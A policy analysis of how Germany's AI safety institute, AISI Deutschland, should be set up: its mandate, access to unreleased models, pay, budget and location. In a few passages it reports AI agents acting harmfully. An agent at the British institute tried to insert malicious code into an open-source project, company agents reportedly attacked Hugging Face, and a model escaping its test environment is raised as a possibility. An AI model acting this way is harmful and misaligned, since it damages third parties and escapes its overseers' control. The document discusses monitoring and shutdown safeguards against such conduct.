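The British institute can discover a dangerous ability in an AI model but can't make a company improve its safeguards or delay a release. Wählisch worries that a German copy could produce excellent research that changes nothing. He wants the government to settle in advance which authority can demand corrections, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur and the AI Office must get involved, and when the public should be told about a danger.

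Both concerns are reasons for a written rule that developers can read before they hand over a model. It could guarantee confidentiality for ordinary findings and list a few exceptions, such as an immediate danger to life or a model that has already escaped its test environment. Some companies would still refuse, but they would at least know the terms, whereas an institute's unclear future mandate gives them a reason to wait.

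### Access to unreleased models

The British institute tests models before release because companies let it. Bitkom attributes this to the institute's reputation, as the institute publishes at leading AI conferences and developers learn something from its tests. On this view, AISI Deutschland would need excellent researchers before it could expect good access, and building that team would probably take years. Even the British arrangement is fragile, and Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports of difficulties there.

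Voluntary access also makes an institute cautious, because a company it criticises too harshly may not give it access to the next model. Companies can mention government testing in their reports without revealing what the testers found.

OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby register entry of 5 August, supports a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad. It describes the project in one sentence and doesn't discuss the design. The support is welcome, but it requires little of OpenAI, and it came only weeks after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An AI company may also prefer an institute that advises and tests to the binding rules Plattner wants. OpenAI's support would mean more if the company promised to let Germany examine its next model before release.

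The federal government has made access to leading models one of its goals. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026) describes a task force report for the National Security Council, dated 2 November, which also calls for closer cooperation with France and Canada. Access here may only mean that German firms and ministries can buy the models, which is much easier to obtain than permission to examine them before release.

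German testers could also get access to models through the AI Act, without depending on a company's goodwill. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, and the Act allows it to appoint independent experts for evaluations. But testers who worked for the AI Office would be helping to enforce the law, which would undermine the trust that everybody wants the institute to build. AISI Deutschland would therefore have to choose between the two roles or keep them strictly apart.

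Whoever gets access must also be able to test safely. In the British incident of July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately connected the agent to the internet and had not actively monitored it. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself and set out to change its methods. Wählisch recommends strict limits on outside connections, constant monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. These measures will be harder for a virtual institute, because someone needs the authority to stop a test at any moment, and neither agency is obviously in charge of the other.

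### Pay, legal form and budget

Frontier AI specialists can earn far more at companies than in the German civil service. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by Rise that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. Rise sells payroll services and the figure covers its own market, but pay has almost certainly risen.

They therefore favour a company owned by the federal government, as KIRA does. It would not be bound by public-sector pay agreements in the same way as an authority, but it would still need an exemption from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, the limit on pay at federally funded bodies. A special 2023 law lets SPRIND, the agency KIRA took as its model, decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons.

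The same law lets SPRIND carry over up to 30 per cent of its yearly allocation, whereas federal money normally expires at the end of the year. With this rule, an institute with 75 million euros a year could keep up to 22.5 million for the next year, which would help if a developer postponed a model that the institute had rented computers to test.

Britain's institute is part of the science and technology ministry, not a separate company. It pays more than the rest of the civil service, so a state body can pay well if the rules allow it. Pralle's team leaves open whether German public law could achieve the same. Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company quickly and a law to grant the pay exemption afterwards. Until that law passes, the company might have to recruit its first and most important people on ordinary terms.

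A company also wouldn't guarantee independence, because the government would be its sole owner, appoint its director and be able to issue instructions. Wählisch mentions the American institute as a warning, since the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and competitiveness. A German law could provide for stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient results, whatever legal form the government chooses.

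The budget proposals are closer together than they look. Over five years, Bitkom's plan would cost at least 325 million euros, and the lowest proposal in the debate, 60 million a year, would cost 300 million. Bitkom puts the British budget at more than 76 million euros and the staff at over 250, or about 300,000 euros per employee, including computers and other costs. At that rate, 60 million a year would support about 200 people.

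Bitkom's most useful funding proposal is to release money only as the institute hires good people. It wants the institute to hire a technical director with an international reputation first, who would then choose the founding team. Britain did something similar in 2023. The prime minister personally helped with recruitment, and the team had attracted leading researchers within eleven weeks. AISI Deutschland has instead started with staff from two agencies and no director.

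### Where should it sit?

Berlin won the first phase because the government wanted the institute near the ministries. The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the chancellery took part in the decision. Other places had campaigned hard. The Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, perhaps including rent for a while, and several research institutions there supported the bid in a letter. Bavaria proposed Munich, and members of the Bundestag spoke up for Dresden and Darmstadt. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters.

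Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for the second phase too. Much of the institute's work will be advice at short notice, sometimes involving classified material, and Germany moved its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. They also expect recruiting to be easier in the capital. The arguments against Berlin are the German tradition of spreading federal institutions across the country and the Saarland's need for new industries. The Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the merits and that the state would try again.

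Saarbrücken has a strong case on research because DFKI, two Max Planck institutes, CISPA and offices of both agencies are close together there. The special audit at CISPA has weakened that case, because an institute that holds confidential models must persuade developers that nothing will leak. The government could also split the work, with the advisers who brief ministers in Berlin and a laboratory elsewhere. This would satisfy more states, but the advisers would see less of the people who run the tests.

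### What has happened since the opening?

On 23 September a panel at a conference in Berlin discussed how to build the institute. AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) lists the vice-president of the Bundesnetzagentur, a head of department from the BSI and a deputy director of the British institute's research unit. Two days later it was still undecided who would lead the institute, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, said that it should not become a traditional public authority. His statement is compatible with making the institute a federal company but doesn't commit the government to doing so.

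News reports up to mid-November 2026 mentioned no appointment, budget or first publication. This is weaker evidence than an official statement, because a line in the federal budget or a confidential assessment could exist without press coverage. In its October answers to parliament, the government again spoke of expanding the institute. It also mentioned up to 250 million euros for secure AI, but this money is for platform services for the administration, not for testing frontier models. The government said it had no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI and referred to continuous monitoring and European rules. Bitkom wants regular reports of this kind, at least on frontier models, to be one of the institute's main tasks.

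The opposition Greens want to go further. Their motion asks the government to give the BSI more staff, money and technology and to turn AISI Deutschland into a strong, independent testing body. It also calls for binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for AI that improves itself or other AI, including a check on how to interrupt and switch off such systems in an emergency, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The Bundestag first debated the motion on 13 November and referred it to its committees. Opposition motions seldom pass, but the coalition may find this one harder to dismiss because it asks for something close to what the head of the BSI had demanded three weeks earlier.
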